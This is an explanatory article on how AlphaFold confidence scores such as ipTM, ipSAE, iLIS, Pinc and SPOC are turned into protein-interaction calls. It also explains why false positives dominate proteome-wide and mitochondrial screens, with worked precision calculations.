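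DockQ would have exposed the same mistake, but it requires a known structure for comparison. Basu and Wallner noted in 2016 that only 7% of known human protein interactions had one. The share has probably grown since, but a newly predicted pair usually has no experimental structure, so the user has to start with the program's own error estimates.

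## Turning a predicted structure into a yes or no

To turn structures into a list of likely interactions, researchers usually reduce the program's error estimates for each pair to one confidence score and then choose a cut-off.

A lower cut-off identifies more of the real interactions, which raises recall, but it also accepts more pairs that do not bind, which raises the false positive rate. To choose a cut-off, researchers score reference pairs whose binding status is known or assumed. For example, they might find the score that only 5% of non-binding pairs reach, then check how many binding pairs reach it. Both the cut-off and the measured recall therefore depend on the reference pairs as well as on the scoring method.

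### Reading a PAE matrix

Most of these scores start from the PAE. *PAE*, a training page from the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI, defines it as the expected error in the position of one residue if the predicted and real structures were aligned on another residue. Dunbrack's *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* (2025) explains that the network divides the possible errors into 64 ranges, each half an ångström wide, and predicts a probability for each. The PAE is the average error, weighted by those probabilities.

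The PAE matrix has a row and a column for every residue in the complex. Each entry is the error, in ångströms, that the program estimates for the column's residue when the structures are aligned on the row's residue. Here is an invented example with three residues from each of two chains.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| **A2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 22 |
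| **A3** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 25 |
| **B1** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| **B2** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| **B3** | 23 | 22 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 0 |

Cambio Training's *Predicting protein complexes* recommends reading such a matrix in blocks. The top left and bottom right blocks show confidence within each chain, while the other two show confidence in how the chains fit together. In this example, the program predicts the positions of B1 and B2 relative to chain A with fairly high confidence, with errors of 3 to 6 Å. Its confidence in the position of B3 is low, even relative to the rest of chain B, so B3 is probably in a flexible tail. The matrix need not be symmetrical. The error for B2 is 5 Å when the structures are aligned on A1, but the error for A1 is 4 Å when they are aligned on B2.

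A high PAE can reveal a misleading arrangement within a single protein as well as between chains. EMBL-EBI gives the example of a DNA repair protein whose two domains look close together in the predicted structure, but the PAE indicates that their relative position is essentially random.

### From the matrix to one number

The TM-score measures how similar a predicted structure is to the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. AlphaFold-Multimer uses its error estimates to predict this score. The version for the whole complex is the predicted TM-score, or pTM. The interface version, ipTM, uses only errors between chains. For two chains, it is approximately:

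ipTM = the highest value, over all residues i, of the average over residues j in the other chain of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ / d₀)²)

The fraction is close to 1 for small errors and close to 0 for large ones. An error equal to d₀ counts as one half. The value of d₀ grows with the number of residues, L:

d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

Evans and colleagues defined L in the ipTM formula as the length of the other chain, but Dunbrack reports that the program uses the combined length of both chains. The program also averages the fraction over all 64 error ranges instead of inserting the PAE directly, though Dunbrack found that the two methods give similar results.

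Suppose the six residues in the table are typical of a complex with 400 residues, for which d₀ is about 7.2 Å. An error of 3 Å then counts as 0.85, 4 Å as 0.76 and 22 Å as 0.10. The three residues of chain B average 0.57 in the row for A2, and the three residues of chain A average 0.82 in the row for B1. No row has a higher average than B1, so ipTM is 0.82.

To rank its structures for the same complex, the program combines the two scores:

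model confidence = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM

Evans and colleagues included some pTM so that the ranking also reflects how well each chain is folded. If two chains fold well but their relative position is unclear, with a pTM of 0.7 and an ipTM of 0.2, the model confidence is only 0.30.

Cambio Training suggests treating an interface as probably reliable if ipTM is above 0.7 and as uncertain if it is below 0.5. *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions* (2025) compared scores on 223 complexes of known structure, each made of two different proteins, and found that ipTM and model confidence were best at distinguishing correct predicted structures from incorrect ones. But all of those pairs bind, unlike most pairs in a screen. Screens also often use full-length proteins with long flexible regions.

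### How flexible regions lower ipTM

If A3 is also in a flexible tail, and its errors relative to chain B are 24 Å, the average in the row for B1 falls to 0.60. No other row has a higher average, so ipTM drops from 0.82 to 0.60, even though the interface and the errors among A1, A2, B1 and B2 have not changed.

Dunbrack showed the same effect with KRAS and part of RAF1, two signaling proteins that bind each other. With only the folded parts, ipTM was 0.9. Adding an artificial disordered stretch to RAF1 alone made no difference, because a residue in RAF1 could still be aligned with a fully ordered KRAS. When each protein had 120 disordered residues, which made up about 41% of the KRAS chain, ipTM fell to 0.59. Averaging 0.9 for the ordered KRAS residues and 0.2 for the disordered ones gives 0.61, close to the program's result.

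The problem can occur even when one chain is ordered. In *actifpTM*, Varga, Ovchinnikov and Schueler-Furman (2024) modeled a short segment of the protein CACYBP bound to the enzyme SIAH1. When they included a longer stretch of CACYBP around the segment, ipTM fell from 0.93 to 0.69, although the predicted binding barely changed.

Removing the flexible regions can raise ipTM, but researchers running a screen often do not know which regions bind. Varga and colleagues also note that modeling only the binding segment tends to work less well, apparently because AlphaFold uses the surrounding sequence. Targeting peptides are a special case because the finished proteins no longer have them. Leaving them in the modeled sequences could add flexible residues to both chains.

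### Repairing the score

The proposed fixes all focus on the part of the structure where the proteins seem to meet, but they differ in how they find that part and what they measure there.

The oldest, pDockQ, estimates the DockQ score a structure would get if the real complex were known. Bryant, Pozzati and Elofsson (2022), in *Improved prediction of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold2*, developed it for the single-chain program, which they had adapted to model pairs. It uses pLDDT, the program's confidence in the local structure around each residue, on a scale from 0 to 100. They multiplied the average pLDDT at the interface by the base-10 logarithm of the number of contacts, and converted the result, x, into a score:

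pDockQ = 0.724 / (1 + e^(−0.052 × (x − 152.611))) + 0.018

With an average pLDDT of 90, an interface with 100 contacts scores about 0.60 and one with 10 contacts about 0.05. The score therefore favors large interfaces and can miss a short segment that binds in a groove. It also does not use the PAE, so two well-folded chains positioned wrongly relative to each other can score well if they have many contacts. Bryant and colleagues found 51% of 1,481 interacting pairs at a 1% false positive rate. But most of their non-interacting pairs came from the bacterium *E. coli*, while the interacting proteins were mainly from eukaryotes, so the test may have been too easy.

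The integrated local interaction score, iLIS, uses only pairs of residues with a PAE of 12 Å or less. Kim, Comjean and colleagues (2026), in *FlyPredictome*, rescale each PAE so that 0 Å counts as 1 and 12 Å as 0, which makes 3 Å count as 0.75. The average is the local interaction score, LIS. Two chains can have a high LIS without touching, so a second score, cLIS, includes only residue pairs within 8 Å of each other. The final score is:

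iLIS = √(LIS × cLIS)

If there are no contacts, cLIS and therefore iLIS are zero. Kim and colleagues tested iLIS on 774 interacting pairs and 6,004 controls, some of which paired a protein with a jellyfish protein or with a secreted fly protein. They chose cut-offs of 0.223 for iLIS and 0.48 for ipTM to give a 10% false positive rate. At these cut-offs, iLIS recovered 47 well-established interactions that ipTM missed. Kim and colleagues left shuffled pairs and short binding segments out of the calibration because including them shifted the cut-off substantially and excluded many known interactions. A published cut-off may therefore not suit a different set of proteins.

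Varga and colleagues' actifpTM stays closer to the original formula. It weights each pair of residues by the predicted probability that they are in contact, so a tail that probably touches nothing has almost no effect. In the SIAH1 example, actifpTM fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. It fell more, from 0.93 to 0.78, for another complex in which a longer segment did change the predicted binding. The calculation needs distance predictions that researchers often do not save, so it is hard to rescore an old screen.

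Dunbrack's ipSAE needs only the structure and the PAE matrix. For alignment on chain A and errors in chain B, it is:

ipSAE(A→B) = the highest value, over residues i in A, of the average of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ / d₀)²) over residues j in B with PAEᵢⱼ below a cut-off

The final score is the higher of ipSAE(A→B) and ipSAE(B→A). Dunbrack also changes d₀, which now depends on how many residues in the scored chain pass the PAE cut-off for residue i. He uses the same formula with this number in place of L, and sets d₀ to 1 if fewer than 27 residues pass.

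The change to d₀ matters because a few residue pairs can have moderately low errors by chance. RAF1 and RIPK1, for example, are not known to bind, but they scored 0.459 with a 15 Å cut-off and the original d₀ of 11.75 Å. Only 75 residues passed the cut-off for the relevant alignment, and recalculating d₀ from that number reduced it to 3.05 Å. An error of 14 Å then counted as about 0.05 instead of 0.41, and the pair's score fell to 0.044.

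Dunbrack tested ipSAE on 40 real pairs whose structures were released after AlphaFold-Multimer's training cut-off, and on 70 pairs made by shuffling proteins from different complexes. With full-length proteins, the ipTM scores of the real and shuffled pairs overlapped between 0.3 and 0.7. ipSAE separated the two groups better. Dunbrack suggests a PAE cut-off of 10 or 15 Å. The test is small, and nobody had shown experimentally that each shuffled pair does not bind.

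Dunbrack also compared the scores on six pairs, four of them from Varga and colleagues' study. All the proteins are full-length except RAF1 in the lysozyme pair, and the ipSAE scores use a 10 Å cut-off.

| Pair | Known to bind? | ipTM | actifpTM | ipSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDM2 and p53 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| SIAH1 and CACYBP | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| KEAP1 and NF2L2 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
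| MAPK10 and SH3BP5 | Yes, but the program chose the wrong segment | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| RAF1 (kinase domain) and lysozyme | No | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| RAF1 and RIPK1 | No | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

No ipTM cut-off could accept MDM2 and p53, a well-known interaction, while rejecting RAF1 and lysozyme. Both actifpTM and ipSAE can separate the three correctly modeled pairs from the two that are not known to bind. The MAPK10 result is harder to judge. A low score is right for the predicted structure, because the segment that really binds was about 100 Å away, but rejecting the pair on that basis would miss a real interaction.

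### A simpler score

The newest of these scores, Pinc, is easier to interpret. In *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score*, Badonyi and Toth-Petroczy (2026) imagine a sphere around one residue, with a radius equal to its PAE, and assume the residue is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. They place a second sphere, with a radius of 12 Å, around a residue in the other chain. The fraction of the first sphere that lies inside the second is the estimated probability that the two residues are in contact.

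If the residues are 6 Å apart and the PAE is 3 Å, the first sphere is inside the second, so the probability is 1. If the PAE is 24 Å, the first sphere contains all of the second and has eight times its volume, so the probability is one eighth. Pinc is the average of these probabilities over all pairs of residues predicted to be within 12 Å of each other. In tests on known complexes, the probabilities closely matched the share of predicted contacts that were real. A Pinc of 0.8 therefore means that about 80% of the predicted contacts are likely to be real, at least for complexes like those in the tests.

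Badonyi and Toth-Petroczy compared Pinc with ipTM, ipSAE and iLIS on five benchmarks: protein pairs, pairs from larger complexes, artificially designed binders, short binding segments, and proteins with DNA or RNA. They also compared it with a specialized score for short segments, making 16 comparisons in all. The difference was not statistically significant in 14 of them. In the other two, Pinc did significantly better than ipTM and ipSAE on the designed binders.

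That does not establish that the scores are equally good. The benchmark for short segments had only 26 real pairs and 26 shuffled ones, so it could easily have missed a sizable difference. In the benchmark of larger complexes, the "negative" examples were badly modeled real interactions. Badonyi and Toth-Petroczy acknowledge that the benchmarks were not designed to find differences between scores. Still, the results give researchers little reason to choose a complicated score over a simple one.

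The article suggests a Pinc cut-off of 0.45 for general screens, chosen for a 5% false positive rate. The cut-off comes from a test with 40 real pairs and 40 shuffled pairs, where 5% is only two shuffled pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.36 to 0.64. The article also says that fewer than 5% of predicted interactions above the cut-off should be false. That does not follow from a 5% false positive rate, because the share of false predictions also depends on how rare real interactions are among the pairs tested.

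### Training a classifier

Another approach is to train a machine learning classifier to combine several measurements. Mischley, Maier and colleagues (2026) did this with examples of real and false pairs in *PPIscreenML is a method for structure-based screening of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold*.

They started with 1,481 real complexes of known structure, a different set from Bryant and colleagues' 1,481. To make the same number of decoys, they replaced both proteins in each complex with the most similarly shaped proteins in their collection. The new pair probably does not bind, but it resembles one that does. They then ran AlphaFold-Multimer on the real pairs and the decoys, producing five structures for each pair.

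PPIscreenML combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Mischley and colleagues began with 57 measurements and found that seven of them worked about as well as all 57. One comes from the PAE and another is the number of charged residues at the interface. The other five come from Rosetta, a program for modeling proteins, and include estimates of attraction and repulsion between the chains. The team used 60% of the pairs for training, 20% for choosing the model and 20% for the final test.

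In that test, a randomly chosen real pair outscored a randomly chosen decoy 88% of the time with PPIscreenML, 84% with ipTM and 71% with pDockQ. Guessing would give 50%. The improvement over ipTM is useful but modest. Bryant and colleagues had reported 87% for pDockQ on their own test, and the difference perhaps shows how much better scores can look when the false pairs are easy to reject.

A higher cut-off excludes more decoys but misses more real pairs. At a PPIscreenML score of 0.95, the classifier accepted 1% of the decoys but found only 16% of the real pairs. At 0.50, it found 93% of the real pairs but accepted 27% of the decoys. Mischley and colleagues recommend a high cut-off for screens of a whole proteome and a lower one for a small family of proteins already known to interact.

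Mischley and colleagues also tested the classifier on one such family, the tumor necrosis factor proteins and their receptors. The 18 signaling proteins and 28 receptors form 504 possible pairs, and an earlier experiment had found that 36 of them bind. For 14 of the 18 signaling proteins, the top-scoring receptor was a real partner. The test is hard because AlphaFold also builds convincing structures for some of the wrong pairs.

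A classifier can also use evidence from outside the structure. In *Predictomes, a classifier-curated database of AlphaFold-modeled protein-protein interactions*, Schmid and Walter (2025) trained one called SPOC on structural measurements and large biological datasets. The biological data could help reject pairs that fit together but have no biological connection. However, Kim and colleagues point out that such data are sparse for poorly studied proteins, which would make SPOC less useful for the uncharacterized proteins in a mitochondrial screen.

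### What the scores do not measure

ipTM estimates how accurately the program has placed the chains, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that two proteins have an 80% chance of binding. Pinc is a probability, but it concerns contacts between residues, not whether the proteins interact. To convert either score into the probability of an interaction, researchers would need to test that score on pairs like those in their screen, including a realistic share that do not bind.

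The scores do not measure binding strength either. Two proteins that stay together for hours and two that separate within a second can both have a well-defined structure while bound, so both pairs can have a low PAE. *Overconfident*, an article by the biotechnology company A-Alpha Bio about its own field, reports that confidence scores filter out many non-binders but do not reliably rank how strongly proteins bind. They are also unreliable for mutations that change a single residue. For example, a confidence score might hardly change for the PYURF mutations that weaken binding to NDUFAF5, since the mutated protein would have nearly the same sequence alignment as the original.

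Whether two proteins interact in a cell also depends on conditions that the program does not model. Proteins in different compartments could score highly even if they never meet. Kim and colleagues note that their predictions do not include chemical modifications, so two proteins that bind only after an enzyme modifies one of them could score poorly and be left out of the catalogue.

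## Why false positives dominate when every pair is tested

Most pairs of proteins do not interact, so when a screen tests every pair, even a low false positive rate can produce more false hits than real ones. The proportion of hits that are false depends on the recall, the false positive rate and the prior frequency, which is the share of tested pairs that interact.

### From error rates to precision

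Suppose a screen tests N pairs, of which a share π interact. It accepts N × π × recall real pairs and N × (1 − π) × false positive rate false ones. Precision is the number of real hits divided by the number of all hits. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The figures in this example are illustrative and not the study's own. Suppose that 3,000 of 630,003 pairs really interact and that the screen finds half of them, or 1,500. At a 5% false positive rate, it also wrongly accepts about 31,350 of the 627,003 pairs that do not interact, so precision is 1,500 / 32,850, or 4.6%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 627 false hits and precision is 70.5%. To reach 90% precision, the screen could accept only about one in 3,800 non-interacting pairs.

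A 5% false positive rate can thus go with a false discovery rate, the share of hits that are false, of more than 95%.

The 5% in the example is realistic for a simple cut-off. Schmid and Walter ran AlphaFold-Multimer on 40,000 random pairs of human proteins, and for about 25% of them the program predicted at least five residue contacts with reasonable confidence. Among the presumed non-interacting pairs that passed this check, 19.4% also had an ipTM above 0.5, a common cut-off. Together, the two filters would accept nearly 5% of non-interacting pairs.

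A screen of every pair needs a very low false positive rate, and low rates are hard to measure. Dunbrack's test of ipSAE used 70 shuffled pairs. Even if a cut-off rejects all 70, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need to test about 3,000 non-interacting pairs and get no false hits.

### A benchmark with one real pair per thousand

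Zhang designed a benchmark to reflect how rare real interactions are. Humans have an estimated 74,000 to 200,000 interactions among about 200 million possible pairs, or between one in 2,700 and one in 1,000. The benchmark contains 3,000 pairs that three databases all list with confidence and 30,000 random pairs with no reported evidence of interaction. That is one real pair for every 10 random ones, so Zhang gave each real pair a weight of 0.01:

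precision = (0.01 × real hits) / (0.01 × real hits + false hits)

A method that accepts 1,500 real pairs and 15 random ones has a precision of 99% if every pair counts equally. With the weights, the 1,500 real pairs count as 15, so precision is 50%.

On this benchmark, AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 did much worse than RoseTTAFold2-PPI, a faster neural network that Zhang's team built to find interacting pairs. But when there was one real pair per 10, AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 beat the other methods, including AlphaFold 2, the version trained on single chains.

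The ranking of methods can change with the ratio of real to random pairs. Suppose method A finds 80% of real pairs at a 1% false positive rate, while method B finds 40% at 0.02%. With one real pair for every 10 random ones, A's precision is 89%, and most researchers would prefer it because it finds twice as many interactions. With one for every 1,000, A's precision falls to 7%, while B's is still 67%. A few random pairs with very high scores therefore have little effect on precision at the first ratio but can make a method's predictions mostly wrong at the second.

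Zhang attributes the poor results partly to the lack of non-interacting pairs in the two programs' training, which may bias them towards producing a bound structure for any pair. RoseTTAFold2-PPI was trained with non-interacting examples, which were random pairs from the same organism with no evidence of a shared function.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. RoseTTAFold2-PPI was also trained on a much larger collection of interfaces, including those between domains of a single protein. The best result at 1 in 1,000 came from combining AlphaFold 2 with the deeper alignments that Zhang's team assembled, and AlphaFold 2 was not trained on non-interacting pairs either. Perhaps training only on chains that bind is worse for this purpose than training on single chains.

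*Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* (Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the result on AlphaFold 3. The study tested the model on 44 well-documented yeast interactions and 198 random pairs. The model did worse than its predecessor at low false positive rates because it assigned very high confidence to its structures for several random pairs.

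### Does staying inside one organelle help?

The Texas A&M screen should be easier than a screen of all human proteins, because two mitochondrial proteins are more likely to interact than two random proteins. Pei, Zhang and Cong (2021), in *Human mitochondrial protein complexes revealed by large-scale coevolution analysis*, screened 605,099 mitochondrial pairs and used 1,563 known interactions as positive controls. That is about one interaction per 387 pairs, not counting any that are undiscovered.

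This table shows the precision at 50% recall for three prior frequencies.

| Share of pairs that interact | 5% false positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Zhang's benchmark) | 1% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 387 (known mitochondrial interactions) | 3% | 11% | 56% | 93% |
| 1 in 210 (the illustration above) | 5% | 19% | 71% | 96% |

Restricting the screen to mitochondria helps, but not enough to make up for a loose cut-off. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold does more than moving from the top row to the bottom row.

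The restriction could also raise the false positive rate, because mitochondrial proteins share features that can mislead the program. Pei and colleagues found that their program often predicted contacts between the targeting peptides of different proteins, although mitochondria cut these peptides off after import. Leaving the peptides out of the scoring improved the results. In the same screen, 13 proteins each had very high scores with eight or more partners, and for 12 of them, most of these partners had little experimental support. Such errors cluster in certain proteins, so the predictions for a protein with many partners may deserve more suspicion than those for a protein with two.

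Modeling proteins in pairs can also wrongly show direct contact between members of the same complex. Pei and colleagues' pairwise models put MT-CO2 and MT-CO3, two parts of an enzyme that uses oxygen, in direct contact, but in the real enzyme a third protein, MT-CO1, separates them. AlphaFold 2 arranged the three correctly when the team modeled them together.

If the prior frequency and the false positive rate both triple, precision stays about the same. Schmid and Walter tested 3,770 pairs of proteins that belong to the same complex but do not touch, and 24% passed their contact check, about the same as for random pairs. This is some evidence that the false positive rate does not rise for proteins in the same complex, but these proteins came from complexes such as the proteasome, and a similar test on mitochondrial proteins would be more informative.

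### Estimating how many pairs interact

The prior frequency is uncertain. Schmid and Walter cite an estimate of up to 1.5 million human interactions, about 20 times the low end of Zhang's range. Counting database entries would inflate the estimate, because many entries are indirect associations. According to Lambourne and colleagues, databases list about 200,000 yeast pairs, while estimates of the number of direct interactions range from 20,000 to 40,000. Counting only the best-supported pairs would give too low a figure, since it leaves out undiscovered interactions.

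A more direct approach would be to test a random sample of mitochondrial pairs in the laboratory. If one pair in 210 interacts, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 48 interactions. Lambourne and colleagues' main assay detected 22% of well-documented yeast interactions and none of 198 random pairs. At that sensitivity, it would find about 10 of the 48. But zero out of 198 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.5%, which would add as many as 150 false hits. The assay has the same base-rate problem as the computer program, so the team would have to retest the hits with other methods and correct for the interactions that each method misses.

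### Pairs from different compartments

Leaving out pairs of proteins that should never meet could raise the prior frequency further. Zhang's main screen included only pairs annotated to the same part of the cell and pairs involving proteins of unknown location. Within mitochondria, the gain would be small. By the MitoCarta3.0 counts, matrix proteins form 86,625 pairs with proteins of the intermembrane space or outer membrane, about 13% of the total. Even if none of these pairs interacted, removing them would raise the prior frequency by only about 15%.

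Filtering pairs by location would also remove some real interactions, because location records can be wrong and a protein may work in more than one place. *Multimodal cell maps as a foundation for structural and functional genomics* (Schaffer, Hu and colleagues, 2025) placed about 30% of 5,147 human proteins in more than one assembly. Newly made proteins also pass through several compartments to reach the matrix, and may bind other proteins along the way.

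Protein pairs that are unlikely to interact provide a check on the screen's false positive rate. If 0.1% of the pairs between the matrix and the outer compartments score above the cut-off, the false positive rate for such pairs is probably no higher than about 0.1%. The rate could be higher for pairs of proteins in the same membrane.

Some hits between proteins in different compartments may be accurate structures. Schmid and Walter point out that such proteins might bind in a test tube but never meet in the cell.

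### Setting a cut-off with random pairs

A team can set a cut-off without estimating the prior frequency separately. It scores a large number of random pairs in the same way as the pairs of interest, which produces a null distribution: the scores to expect when proteins do not interact. The false discovery rate at a given cut-off is then approximately:

false discovery rate = (share of random pairs above the cut-off × number of pairs tested) / number of hits

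Rare interactions still lower precision, but they do so here by reducing the number of hits.

Schaffer and colleagues used this approach in a map of human bone cancer cells. They had grouped proteins into assemblies using microscope images and experiments that capture a protein together with its partners. They then ran AlphaFold-Multimer on 1,666 pairs from assemblies with fewer than 10 proteins and scored each pair by the median model confidence of five structures. For the null distribution, they used random pairs that did not share an assembly this small. They set the cut-off at a score of 0.39, where the estimated false discovery rate was 30%. Of the pairs that passed, 161 also had a confidently predicted residue at the interface.

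If the 30% still applied after that check, about 48 of the 161 would be false. That may be acceptable for a list of structures to investigate. Schaffer and colleagues had first used experiments to find proteins likely to be together, so the cut-off of 0.39 would probably be much too low for a screen of every possible pair.

The 2,895 hits in the Texas A&M screen are 0.46% of the pairs tested, so the false positive rate cannot have been much higher than 0.46%, even if every hit is false. This rules out anything like the 5% in the first example. A rate of 0.05% would mean about 315 false hits and 89% precision, a rate of 0.1% about 630 and 78%, and a rate of 0.2% about 1,260 and 56%. The university's release does not give the rate, and the number of hits is compatible with all three.

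False hits are also likely to be more common among the unreported pairs, because earlier evidence supports the others. In the 0.1% case, if all 630 false hits were unreported pairs, 43% of those pairs would be wrong, compared with 22% of the whole catalogue.

### SPOC and Predictomes

The right cut-off also depends on how a researcher chose the pairs, as tests of SPOC show. SPOC, the classifier behind the online database Predictomes, combines the votes of many decision trees to judge whether an interaction is real. It uses structural measurements as well as biological data such as whether the two proteins' genes are active together and how often earlier experiments detected the pair.

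Schmid and Walter trained SPOC on real pairs from known structures and from experiments that chemically link neighboring proteins. Their false examples included random pairs and proteins that share a complex without touching. They then tested SPOC on 30 proteins, mixing one real partner of each with 1,000 random proteins. The real partner's median rank under SPOC was first. For one protein, UVSSA, the best standard score ranked the real partner seventh, which could put it below 100th place in a screen of all human proteins.

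Schmid and Walter also varied the number of false pairs per real one from 1 to 128. At 128 to 1, SPOC found 50.4% of the real pairs at a 5% false discovery rate, while the best standard score found 11.3%. These figures leave out interactions for which AlphaFold-Multimer did not produce a suitable structure. Allowing for those, they estimated SPOC's recall at about 20%.

For a search of the whole proteome, the recommended SPOC score is at least about 0.89, for a 5% false discovery rate. If an experiment has already narrowed the candidates, 0.5 to 0.75 may be enough for the same rate. *EndoMAP.v1 charts the structural landscape of human early endosome complexes* (2025) treated scores above 0.33 as possible direct interactions, but its 4,165 pairs all came from a chemical linking experiment.

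Schmid, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions*, later calibrated SPOC for a harder search. They assumed 200,000 real interactions among 200 million pairs and tested samples with the same ratio, 250 real pairs and 249,750 random ones. A score of 0.86 gave a 10% false discovery rate, and 0.5 gave 50%. A score of 0.5 can therefore be fairly strong evidence for a pair that an experiment suggested, but a pair with that score from a blind search is no more likely to be real than false.

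Predictomes now lists the estimated false discovery rate next to each SPOC score. The estimate assumes a search of the whole proteome, so it may be too high for a pair that a biologist already had good reason to suspect. Zhang found the same pattern with a different scoring system. Random pairs typically needed an interaction probability close to 0.99, while pairs with earlier evidence could reach the same precision at substantially lower values.

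### Problems with the reference pairs

All these estimates depend on researchers having classified the reference pairs correctly, but a random pair is only presumed not to interact. In one of Schmid and Walter's ranking tests, the 1,000 random proteins for SLF1 included RAD18, a known partner, and the SPOC classifier ranked it near the top. A simple count would have recorded this correct prediction as a false positive.

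Researchers can remove known interactions like this one from a random sample, but not undiscovered ones. If one pair in 1,000 interacts, a random sample of 249,750 pairs contains about 250 interactions, as many as the positive set in Schmid and colleagues' calibration. They removed pairs with existing evidence of interaction, and acknowledge that the real interactions left in the sample probably make their false discovery rates too high.

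The problem is also serious in Zhang's benchmark, where the 30,000 random pairs could include up to about 30 real interactions, minus any that the evidence check removed. A method with 50% recall reaches 90% precision there only if it accepts at most one random pair, so one undiscovered interaction could change the result. *DirectContacts2* (2026) reused the same random pairs to evaluate another method, so flaws in those pairs can affect more than one map.

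Random pairs can also make a method look too good because many are easy to reject. Two random human proteins often work in different parts of the cell, so a classifier that uses location data can reject them even if its structural scoring is poor. In a mitochondrial screen, both proteins in every pair are found in mitochondria, so location data is much less useful. A false positive rate measured on random human pairs may therefore underestimate the rate for mitochondrial pairs. A fairer test would use mitochondrial pairs, including proteins from the same complex that do not touch.

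Some researchers choose negatives by function instead. *T3SS effector and regulator discovery by predicting interacting partners of T3SS chaperones* (2026) looked for partners of proteins that help a bacterium inject toxins into cells. The negatives were 3,500 pairs between these helper proteins and the products of essential genes, which are very unlikely to be part of the injection system. This reduces the risk that some of the negatives really interact. But only seven known pairs served as positives, so finding one more or one fewer of them would change the measured recall by 14 percentage points.

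The positive pairs are also biased because databases contain what biologists have chosen to study. The three databases that Zhang compared each list roughly 69,000 to 77,000 confident human interactions, but they share only 3,988. Pairs on which all three agree are probably well studied and relatively easy to detect, so a method's recall on them may overstate its recall on obscure proteins. In yeast, Lambourne and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 produced confident structures for 37% of the well-documented interactions in their study, but for only 14% of the newly discovered ones without earlier structural models. The well-documented pairs had larger interfaces on average, which are easier for the program to predict.

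Classifiers that use earlier experiments can reinforce the bias toward well-studied proteins. SPOC's most important biological feature was the number of experiments supporting a pair in the BioGRID database. In Schmid and colleagues' screen, proteins with more than 10 publications averaged about two high-confidence partners, while those with 10 or fewer averaged 0.5. Well-studied proteins may really have more partners, but Schmid and colleagues think the training data explain much of the difference. The release does not say whether the Texas A&M team used earlier experiments. If the team relied on structure alone, it avoided that bias but had less evidence for rejecting false pairs.

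Laboratory tests can show whether a cut-off was too loose. Lambourne and colleagues tested all 1,505 pairs in an earlier AI-predicted map of yeast. Only the 969 pairs (64%) with a contact probability of at least 0.95 had results similar to those of well-documented interactions. For Zhang's human map, they tested a random sample of 3,222 pairs and raised the cut-offs until the results matched those for well-supported interactions from the literature. About 89% of the predictions met the stricter cut-offs, and new interactions were disproportionately common among those that did not.

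## Other computational maps and what they found

The closest forerunner of the Texas A&M screen is a preprint that Pei and colleagues posted five years earlier, in September 2021, a month before DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold-Multimer. They investigated the same question about the same set of proteins. *Bioinformatics* published the final version in 2022, with the same three new interactions in its abstract. The figures here are from the preprint.

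### Two programs in sequence

Pei and colleagues started with 1,118 proteins from MitoCarta3.0. They dropped about 5% of the pairs because the two proteins together were too long for their GPUs, which left 605,099 pairs. For each protein, they searched 2,568 eukaryotic genomes and kept at most one match per species. For each pair, they then joined the two proteins' alignments wherever a species had both.

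They estimated that running AlphaFold 2 on every pair would have taken roughly 100,000 GPU hours, which they considered infeasible. That is about ten minutes per pair, the same as in Dickens's test at Texas A&M.

They therefore began with a stripped-down version of RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor from the University of Washington. This version estimates the distances between residues without building a three-dimensional model. For each pair of residues, the team added up the probabilities of all distances below 10 Å. The highest total became the score for the protein pair, so one contact predicted with high probability was enough for a high score.

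Only 401 pairs went on to AlphaFold 2. At ten minutes per pair, one GPU could process them in less than three days. AlphaFold 2 gave 136 pairs a contact probability above 0.5. Of these, 118 had prior support, meaning that at least three studies in BioGRID reported the pair or that similar proteins touch in a known structure. Precision was therefore at least 87%, and could be higher because small-scale studies supported some of the other 18. But the 118 were only 7.5% of the 1,563 mitochondrial pairs that met the same standard.

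### What the filter cost

The screen had too few candidates for high recall. Even if all 401 had been real and AlphaFold 2 had accepted every one, it would have found only 26% of the 1,563.

AlphaFold 2 also has limits. When Pei and colleagues ran it directly on the 473 pairs with at least three BioGRID studies, only 120 (25%) scored above 0.5. Some of the others may belong to the same complex without touching. If AlphaFold 2 recovered a quarter of all 1,563 pairs, it would find about 400, more than three times as many as the two-stage screen did. This estimate is rough because most of the 1,563 pairs qualified through known structures, and AlphaFold 2 may do better on those. Still, the filter probably removed most of the interactions that AlphaFold 2 could have found.

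Running AlphaFold 2 on every pair, without the RoseTTAFold filter, would also have added about 600,000 chances of a false positive. RoseTTAFold had already removed more than 99.9% of the pairs, so the 87% applies to candidates that both programs selected.

In an earlier screen of bacterial proteins, Cong's team acknowledged the same weakness and partly remedied it. The team let pairs skip the fast early steps if they had experimental evidence or if their genes belonged to the same operon, a group of neighboring bacterial genes that the cell reads together. This added 814 pairs that passed the later steps, roughly doubling the total to 1,618. But experimental evidence can't help find a pair that nobody has reported, and operons offer little help with human genes.

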